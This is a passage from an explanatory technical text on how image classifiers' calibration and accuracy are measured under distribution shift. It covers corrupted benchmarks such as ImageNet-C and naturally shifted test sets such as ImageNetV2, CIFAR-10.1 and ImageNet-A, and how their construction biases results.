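Corrupted test sets avoid two of the problems just described. Each corrupted copy of ImageNet has the same number of images and the same labels as the original, so sample size and label quality explain little of any increase in a network's ECE on the copy. The remaining explanation is the damage to the pixels, which researchers choose.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

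*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies each of 15 software-generated corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. Many of the corruptions imitate faults in real photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to stop researchers from testing only on the image faults that suited their own methods.

| Group | Corruptions | Some real causes |
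|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | dim light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | enlarging a small image, saving a smaller file |

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 75 versions of each image and 3.75 million images in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so that, for example, no two images have the same fog. They made CIFAR-10-C by corrupting the CIFAR-10 test images in the same way. They also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the main test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. They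 discouraged training on the main corruptions but allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

The design spread because it is cheap and easy to control. Nobody has to label the new images, since adding artificial fog to a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label. Researchers can also increase the severity step by step, which they can't do with a collection of natural photographs, to find the point at which accuracy and confidence diverge.

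*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. This makes sense for testing accuracy but less sense for testing calibration, because a network can be perfectly calibrated on unrecognisable images by giving them very low confidence.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, translations or objects blocking the view. An average over the 15 corruptions therefore gives noise and blur almost half the weight, however often a particular camera produces them.

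### Mean corruption error

Severity 3 fog may do far more harm than severity 3 brightness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates. They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. For a network f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

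where E is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A low mCE may only mean that a network is accurate on clean images. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 44% to an average of 80%, and a newer network's from 24% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80 = 78%, but its relative corruption error is 38/36 = 106%, because its error rises by 38 percentage points and AlexNet's by 36. ResNet-50's actual results are similar, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet once they accounted for clean accuracy.

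They also say that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong. Any baseline does put the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice can change which network scores better. Suppose the baseline's error rates on two corruptions are 90% and 50%. Network A's are 60% and 40%, and network B's are 72% and 30%. B has the lower mCE, 70% against 73%. With an always-wrong baseline, the mCE is just the average error, and A has the lower mCE, 50% against 51%.

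The mCE measures only accuracy. Calibration studies usually average the ECE over the corruptions without normalising it, so the corruptions that cause the largest calibration errors contribute most to the average.

### Averages that don't match

Studies differ in how many of the 19 corruptions (15 main and four extra) they use. Ovadia and colleagues used 16, including Gaussian blur, one of the extras. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) averages over all 19 but reports a separate figure for the main 15 when it compares its results with published ones. This precaution is worth copying because the two averages can differ. If a network has an average ECE of 10% on the main 15 and 5% on the extras, its average over all 19 is 8.9%, which could be mistaken for an improvement over an older result of 10% on the main 15.

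The choice of severities can matter even more. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) gives an ordinary network's average ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at each severity. The mean over all five severities is 19.4%, but at severity 5, the only level some studies use, the average is 31.5%.

The same corruption may also produce different pixels in different studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the Gaussian noise images have a little compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied the corruptions in memory, without JPEG compression, and warn that this difference can change results, especially for fine-grained corruptions.

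### How calibration fell with severity

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on 80 distortions (16 types at five severities). They compared the plain network with six alternatives:

- temperature scaling, fitted on clean validation images;
- dropout, which switches off random units in the network and averages 128 such predictions;
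- deep ensembles of ten networks;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI);
- cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that affect only the last layer.

The table gives the ECE at the median of the distorted versions and at the 75th percentile, where the damage to calibration is greater.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
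| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | not reported | not reported |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The ensembles' advantage is clearest under heavy damage. On CIFAR-10, dropout is slightly better calibrated at the median, but the ensemble's ECE is well below every other method's at the 75th percentile. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because ten networks have more capacity than one. Doubling the number of filters in plain and dropout networks did not help under medium or heavy shift, so capacity is probably not the reason. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

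Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit as the damage increased. On ImageNet, it reduced the plain network's ECE by 46% at the 25th percentile of the distorted versions and by 21% at the 75th. Krishnan and Tickoo's results by severity show the decline more directly. Their version of temperature scaling also fits one temperature on clean images, but picks the value that best matches high uncertainty to wrong answers. The figures are average ECEs on CIFAR-10, with severity 0 meaning clean images.

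| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 4.6% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| With one fitted temperature | 2.1% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 27.7% |

Temperature scaling removes more than half of the calibration error at severity 1 and about an eighth at severity 5. These results are for residual networks from 2019 and 2020, and in some recent models the ECE falls as severity rises. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse, as in Ziomek and colleagues' 2026 test of a vision transformer on heavily corrupted ImageNet images. This may be because a network that is underconfident on clean images needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every image, including corrupted ones that it often misclassifies.

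To avoid relying on clean images to fit the temperature, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, corrupt a labelled calibration set at several intensities and fit a temperature to each version. For a new batch of unlabelled images, they use the temperature from the calibration set whose average confidence is closest to the batch's. In their example, the test images had elastic distortion and the calibration sets had pixelation, and the closest match in confidence also gave the lowest calibration error. This method works only if equal average confidence implies similar accuracy. Images from a shift that lowers accuracy but leaves confidence high would look like clean data and get the wrong temperature.

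Ovadia and colleagues also tested their methods on news articles, DNA sequences and advertising records. Ensembles did best on the first two. On the advertising data, where the shift replaced categories with random ones, ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift but not the best calibration. The median ECE was 0.100 for ensembles, 0.085 for dropout and 0.097 for the plain network. Temperature scaling raised the plain network's ECE to 0.113.

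### Why the digits had a different winner

On MNIST, SVI was the least accurate method on unshifted digits but had by far the best Brier score once Ovadia and colleagues had rotated or moved them far enough. It still did fairly well on CIFAR-10, where its Brier score at the 75th percentile was 0.604, second only to the ensemble's 0.572. For ImageNet they report results only for last-layer SVI, so the reversal from MNIST to ImageNet compares two different versions of the method.

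The SVI method also differed slightly between the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, Ovadia and colleagues replaced the weights of every layer with distributions. On CIFAR-10, they replaced one layer in each residual branch, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function to get the network to train. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect the difficulty of training SVI in deep networks.

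Krishnan and Tickoo's results support this explanation. They got SVI to work in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by choosing better starting values for the weight distributions, then added a training penalty for high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct answers. On heavily distorted images, the resulting network had a lower ECE than the ensemble and similar accuracy. The penalty contributed to this, so the result doesn't show that SVI alone would have had a lower ECE than the ensemble.

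Another of their tests measured how often a method assigned a heavily blurred image more uncertainty than a clean one. Even plain SVI beat the ensemble on ImageNet, by 96.4% to 95.5%, but it lost on CIFAR-10, by 85.9% to 90.7%. The test used one type of blur at one severity, and the ImageNet difference is small.

The kind of shift could also have favoured SVI on the digits. Rotation can change which digit an image shows, whereas noise doesn't change the object in a photo. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, but its label is still 6, so a network that confidently calls it a 9 is counted as confidently wrong. SVI had the lowest confidence overall of the methods compared, which would help it on images that no longer matched their labels.

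A method with low confidence also looks better calibrated than a more confident one when accuracy falls far enough. Suppose one method has an average confidence of 0.6 and another 0.9, and neither average changes under shift. When both methods are 95% accurate, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.35 and 0.05, so the second looks far better. At 40% accuracy, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.50, so the first looks better. The experimenter controls how far accuracy falls, and so partly decides which method looks better.

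Ovadia and colleagues found that a fully connected network gave much the same results on MNIST as the convolutional one, so the ranking there was not specific to one network design. Separating the effect of the images from that of the shift would require adding noise and blur to the digits and rotating the photographs.

### Training on something that looks like the test

Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered copies of its images. A researcher can follow the rule against training on the 15 corruptions and still use alterations that closely resemble them. Mintun and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with motion blur. Networks trained on images made by overlaying shifted or rotated copies did much better on motion-blurred photographs than networks with ordinary training, while those trained on colour changes did no better. None of the networks had been trained on motion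 blur, but overlaying several slightly displaced copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

To measure this resemblance, they describe an alteration t by how much it changes an image's features in a trained network, averaged over many images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\bigr]$$

Here f̂(x), the features of image x, is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average features to those of the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the method. The measure uses the nearest alteration because networks learn well from rare examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

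They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness.

This raised the question of how well augmentation would work on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C to form ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, with the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

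| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Improvement on C | Improvement on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
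| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All the augmentation methods did worse on the new corruptions, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost seven eighths of its advantage. On ImageNet-C it matched AugMix, which overlays several altered copies of an image, but on the new set it was four points behind. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian had a lower error rate than AutoAugment on the old corruptions (17.0% against 19.4%) but a higher one on the new corruptions (23.8% against 21.0%).

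ImageNet-C̄ does not seem to be harder in general. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, did not consistently do worse on it, and three made fewer errors. However, the last three rows of the table come from published networks with different training settings, so the differences between methods are not accurate to the decimal places shown.

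The new set's average also depends on which corruptions are included, as the old set's did. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. There is also little reason to think that sparkles and checkerboards are closer to what cameras produce than fog and blur are.

Mintun and colleagues recommend using some corruptions for development and different ones for the final test, as with any other data. The four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich suit this poorly because they resemble the main 15. The 2025 paper on stylised augmentation follows part of the advice by testing on both the C and C̄ versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

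Their experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, but training on noisy images probably affects calibration too. The loss function penalises confident mistakes on those images, which should improve calibration on similar corruptions but do little for others. For a camera that produces mainly noise, Patch Gaussian might still be the right choice.

### Damage designed by a network

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a neural network to make the shifted images. The network turns a photograph into an altered version, and its training objective has two additional terms. One rewards it for making the result look different from the original. The other penalises disagreement within an ensemble of T classifiers, measured by the mutual information

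$$I(x)=H\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t}p_t(x)\Bigr]-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t}H\bigl[p_t(x)\bigr]$$

where p_t(x) is the list of class probabilities from classifier t and H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. If one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99, the disagreement is 0.64. If both choose "cat", it is zero.

The second term should keep the image in its class, but it also favours images that classifiers label with high confidence. Two classifiers that both assign equal probability to "cat" and "dog" would also score zero, but Mukhoti and colleagues report that in practice the images produced confident predictions, many of them wrong. The table gives the ECE for the best and worst calibrated of four vision transformers. The ImageNet-C figures are for severity 5 only, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of the ImageNet classes.

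| Test set | ViT-L/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 2.35% | 3.70% |
| ImageNet-R | 4.79% | 7.69% |
| ImageNetV2 | 7.30% | 8.15% |
| ImageNet-C, average | 9.42% | 11.32% |
| ImageNet-A | 12.67% | 23.13% |
| ImageNet-C, worst corruption | 13.44% | 19.21% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 14.97% | 17.64% |
| Learned shift | 22.76% | 29.15% |

The difference was even larger on CIFAR-10, where six convolutional networks had an average ECE of 12% to 18% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and 50% to 56% on the learned shift.

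Distance from the training images doesn't explain these numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues used a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are, and found that some CIFAR-10-C corruptions were further from the CIFAR-10 training images than the learned shift was. Yet the learned shift had a higher ECE than any of them. The objective that produced the images therefore seems to matter more than how different they look. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance on common corruptions from performance on distortions tailored to fool a classifier. The learned shift lies between the two, because its maker shaped the images using classifiers other than the ones under test.

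Part of the ECE may also come from images that no longer show their class. Mukhoti and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 labels with another ensemble and report that its predictions broadly matched. That fits poorly with an ECE of 50%, because a network that is overconfident throughout and has an ECE that high can't be right on more than half the images. A check by people would have shown whether the images still match their labels.

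The choice of shift affected the size of the calibration error more than the ranking of the networks. The four transformers ranked in the same order on the learned shift as on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst of the six networks stayed the same, although Inception-v3 dropped from second to fifth. Either test would therefore give similar rankings of these networks by calibration, but these results can't be used to predict how overconfident a network will be under shift in general.

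### The case for corrupted images

Corrupted image sets give experimenters more control than any alternative their critics have offered. A newly collected set of photographs differs from the old one in subjects, cameras, labels and difficulty at once. With ImageNet-C, a researcher can compare a network's predictions on the same photograph of a dog with and without blur, and attribute any change to the blur. Other laboratories can download the same files and repeat the test.

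Many of the corruptions also occur in real photographs. Sensors produce noise in dim light, and lenses ice over. An engineer who knows that a camera will be moving can learn from the motion blur results and ignore the snow results. The imitation is rough in places, since real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions one at a time, while a dim photograph is often both noisy and blurred.

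*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a high positive correlation between models' performance on synthetic and on real corruptions in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. This supports using synthetic corruptions to compare segmentation models. It doesn't show that synthetic and real corruptions reduce performance by the same amount, and it provides little evidence about the calibration of image classifiers. Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether scores on corrupted images predict performance on photographs that differ naturally from the training data.

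The severity levels are becoming outdated. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, dropped visibly only from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. Of the 19 corruptions, only these two lowered accuracy consistently across the networks tested, so *SwordBench* used just those two for its detailed results. LAION-C, a newer set, uses distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models pretrained on much of the web.

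## How images are chosen for naturally shifted test sets

Unlike a corrupted test set, a natural-shift test set consists of new, unaltered photographs, and its makers must choose which to keep. Their choice affects measured accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) drew three versions of ImageNetV2 from one pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on one version than on the original validation images, and 2.1 points higher on another.

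### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 from about 2,000 leftover pictures in Tiny Images by repeating the steps that produced CIFAR-10. Two of the researchers sorted the pictures by the original written rules, a job paid students had done for CIFAR-10. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images. The best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method that uses no deep learning fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

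"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" considers three explanations for why networks lost accuracy on its new test images. Chance can't account for drops of this size, since the margin of error on 2,000 images is about two points at most. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images over the years, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The remaining explanation is that the new images differed from the old ones, even though the same sort of people had applied the same rules to the same source.

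In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues could not identify how their new CIFAR-10 test images differed from the original ones. They looked at the new images that most networks got wrong and found that people could recognise all of them. They also added 1,010 of the new images to the training set, trained a VGG network on it, and tested the network on the rest. Its accuracy was 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, against 84.9% without the extra images. They took this as evidence that the new and original sets don't differ much. The test is weak because the added images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set.

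Another team later made CIFAR-10.2 from the same source with different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the shift in both new sets to how the annotators filtered the images. It contrasts them with CINIC-10 and STL-10, which have a CIFAR-like format but take their images from ImageNet. STL-10 also has a monkey class where CIFAR-10 has frogs, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 cannot label the monkey images correctly.

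### Test images that resemble training images

Part of any drop may occur because the original test set was too easy. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for CIFAR test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. They trained a small network, used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image, and had one person inspect the pairs in order of distance. In most of the duplicate pairs they found, both images came from the same camera shot but differed in cropping, position or colour.

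Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. Recht and colleagues had put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the estimate depends heavily on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and called the resulting datasets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The table gives their results for a 110-layer ResNet.

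| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a near-duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Error on those images | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error on the whole original test set | 5.26% | 26.05% |
| Error after replacing all duplicates | 5.77% | 29.24% |

Across six networks, the error rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% drop given in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in errors. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks with almost equal scores swapped places.

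The replacement images seem unusually hard. On CIFAR-10, removing the duplicates without replacing them would raise the ResNet's error only from 5.26% to about 5.4%. With the replacements, the error is 5.77%, so the network must have misclassified about 16% of them. This is close to its 14.8% error on CIFAR-10.1, whose images other people picked from the same source. Barz and Denzler took care to avoid bias, but they approved a picture only if it did not closely resemble its nearest neighbours in the existing data, which would tend to favour unusual pictures. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives an error of about 37% on the replacements and 28% on the original images without duplicates.

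Duplicates therefore explain very little of the 8.3 points that a ResNet of this kind lost between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. They matter more for calibration on CIFAR-100, where nearly a tenth of the test images are duplicates and a network can be almost certain about them and almost always right. If this was true of the overconfident ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues tested, its ECE of 16.5% would be about 18% without the duplicates.

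### Three versions of ImageNetV2

For the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, as the original team had done, for photographs uploaded at about the same time as the original images. They then repeated the original vote on Amazon Mechanical Turk, showing each grid of 48 pictures to at least ten workers. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Every grid also contained a few of the original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure old and new images in the same way.

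The researchers then chose ten images per class under each of three rules. Matched frequency reproduces the spread of selection frequencies measured for the original images of the class. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would too. Threshold 0.7 takes images that at least 70% of workers selected, and top images takes those with the highest frequencies. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

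| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 0.71 | | |
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Top images | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Average accuracy differs by up to 14 points across ImageNetV2's three versions, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published in the years after AlexNet. Papers that mention ImageNetV2 without naming a version usually mean the matched-frequency one, which its creators intended as the closest copy of the original.

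Recht and colleagues measured only accuracy, but the choice of version must affect calibration results too. Suppose a network is 76% accurate on the validation images and its average confidence is 0.76 on every set. With the average changes in the table, it would be overconfident by about 12 points on matched frequency and 3 points on threshold 0.7, and underconfident by 2 points on top images. A real network's confidence would probably also vary between the sets, since what makes people hesitate over an image is often visible in it. A calibration study would aim to measure how closely confidence follows accuracy as accuracy changes, and a single version gives only one pair of values.

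Workers selected the images in the threshold 0.7 test set more often than the originals (a selection frequency of 0.85 versus 0.71), yet networks did worse on them. Either something in these images is difficult for networks but not for people, or the two frequencies aren't comparable.

### Why ten votes leave harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that estimated selection frequencies aren't comparable across image pools. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and the same estimate can imply different things about images from different pools.

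Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of all workers would select and unclear ones that 50% would select. The test's makers keep images that got exactly 8 of 10 votes. The probability of that result is

$$\binom{10}{8}0.9^8\,0.1^2=0.194 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{10}{8}0.5^{10}=0.044$$

for a clear and an unclear image respectively. If the pool is half clear and half unclear, the share of clear images among those kept is 0.194/(0.194 + 0.044), or 82%. If the pool is 90% clear, the share is 98%.

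| Pool | Clear images among those with 8 votes | Their average true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Half clear, half unclear | 82% | 0.83 |
| 90% clear, 10% unclear | 98% | 0.89 |

All the kept images have a measured frequency of 0.8, but their true averages differ by 0.06. The Flickr candidates resemble the mixed pool, because many search results show the class badly or not at all. The original validation images resemble the clearer pool, because an earlier group of workers had already voted to remove most of the bad ones. Matching the two on ten votes therefore fills the new set with images whose measured frequency is higher than their true frequency. If a network classified 85% of the clear images correctly and 40% of the unclear ones, it would score 84% on the images from the clearer pool and 77% on those from the mixed pool.

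More votes reduce the problem. If the makers kept images with 32 of 40 votes instead, the true average would be 0.90 for both pools, to two decimal places. Engstrom and colleagues derive a general version for a simple case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. With n votes per image, the matched set has the distribution

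$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

where s is the true frequency. With α = β = 2 and ten votes, 29% of the distribution is still that of unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 votes the share is 9%, and it never quite reaches zero.

The same reasoning may explain the odd result for threshold 0.7. Its average of 0.85 is probably too high, because it comes from the same votes that Recht and colleagues used to choose the images. The original images were not chosen using those votes, so their average of 0.71 doesn't have this problem.

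### How much of the drop remains

To test the argument, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image, mixing original ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images in each grid. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier vote, the averages were 71% for the original images and 73% for ImageNetV2.

Both averages were much higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record. This change in workers, rather than luck in the first vote, could have reversed the order, so they went back to the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their theory predicts. When they chose images with five votes and checked them with the remaining votes, the first five had overstated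 the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

They then estimated what networks would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the originals. The basic method is reweighting. If images with a given frequency are twice as common in the original set as in ImageNetV2, each such ImageNetV2 image counts twice.

| Method | Remaining accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
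| Reweighting by the 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a correction for the error left in 40 votes | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The correction in the third row is the jackknife, which leaves out one vote at a time to see how the result depends on the number of votes. The last method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the networks' accuracy at each frequency. By this estimate, about 70% of the original drop comes from the difference in selection frequency. The exact figure depends on the chosen curves, but even the plain reweighting, which makes no assumptions about their shape, removes half of the drop.

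Engstrom and colleagues could not correct two other biases. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown, which makes the votes noisier than assumed in the model. Also, two groups of workers, several years apart, approved the original images, but only the later group approved the new ones. Both biases could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points.

The correction changes the explanation for the errors on ImageNetV2, but the networks still misclassify the additional images. Recht and colleagues had already concluded that networks fail to generalise to slightly harder images, but they thought they had matched the sets for selection frequency. If they had not, there is less reason to believe that networks are sensitive to some unknown feature of new photographs.

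The four researchers who made ImageNetV2 don't seem to have published a direct reply, but all of them contributed to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020). That paper reports that five trained people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while all the networks did worse on ImageNetV2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) cites this as evidence that an ideal classifier would have no substantial accuracy gap between the two.

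This finding suggests that the new images are clear enough to classify, but it is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' account. A trained person with time to compare similar classes may correctly label a picture that a third of crowd workers would pass over in a grid of 48. The networks' extra errors on such pictures are real, but they are not good evidence of how the networks would perform on a new sample with the same mix of easy and hard pictures as the old one.

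In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for the accuracy gap: more of the ImageNetV2 images show several classes. They found more than one valid label for about 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 and 16% of the original validation images. When they accepted any valid label, the gap across 315 networks shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and it was below one point for 78 of them.

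However, the two counts come from different labelling procedures. The labels for the original images are from Beyer and colleagues, while Anzaku and colleagues use a later set of their own for ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 images from each set and found several labels for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images, a much smaller difference. The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues also found more than one class in a third of the original images. If the ImageNetV2 procedure simply accepts labels more readily, more mistakes count as correct there, and the gap looks smaller than it is. Measuring how much of the gap this explains would require labelling both sets by the same procedure.

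### Images chosen because a network fails on them

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes downloading pictures from sites such as iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then discarding every picture that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class a probability above 0.15. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), people then removed pictures with several objects, and the finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

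The ResNet-50 used as the filter misclassifies every picture in the test set by design, so its score doesn't measure its robustness. Other networks' scores depend on how many of its mistakes they share. Suppose another network is exactly as accurate as ResNet-50 on the whole pool of downloaded pictures, and correctly classifies 40% of those that ResNet-50 gets wrong. On the filtered pictures, it would score 40% and ResNet-50 would score zero. If the makers had used the other network as the filter, ResNet-50 would score 40% and the other network would score zero.

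Taori and colleagues compared 204 networks and found that filtering ImageNet-A with ResNet-50 had affected the results. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They found no such change in slope for test sets built without filtering by a network.

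They compare this with Swag, a language test whose makers also filtered it against existing models. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the new model BERT scored 86%. Rapid progress on a filtered test can mean new models make different mistakes from the old ones.

Keeping only the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong has a more drastic effect on ECE. Suppose ResNet-50 and another network both have a confidence of 0.8 on each of 1,000 images, and each classifies 800 of them correctly, so both are perfectly calibrated. The filter keeps the 200 images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Its confidence on them is still 0.8 but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 0.8. If the other network classifies 80 of the 200 correctly, its accuracy is 40% and its ECE is 0.4. Both ECEs rise because the filter removed correct predictions that the networks'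 probabilities took into account, not because the probabilities were faulty.

ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so a high ECE on it is not enough to show that a network will be overconfident on difficult photographs in general. A low ECE doesn't prove good calibration either, since the network may share few of ResNet-50's errors. Two of the vision transformers that Mukhoti and colleagues tested had ECEs less than a point apart on ImageNetV2 but more than ten points apart on ImageNet-A. We can't tell from these figures how much of the larger difference is due to the way ImageNet-A's images were selected.

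Some tests made from video select the hardest images for each network separately. Taori and colleagues use two such tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, made up of short runs of frames that look almost the same to people. A network passes a run only if it correctly classifies every frame within ten of the central one. This rule treats all networks alike, but it measures worst-case accuracy. A network with an independent 98% chance of classifying each of 21 frames correctly would pass only 65% of runs. Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, so the actual penalty is smaller.

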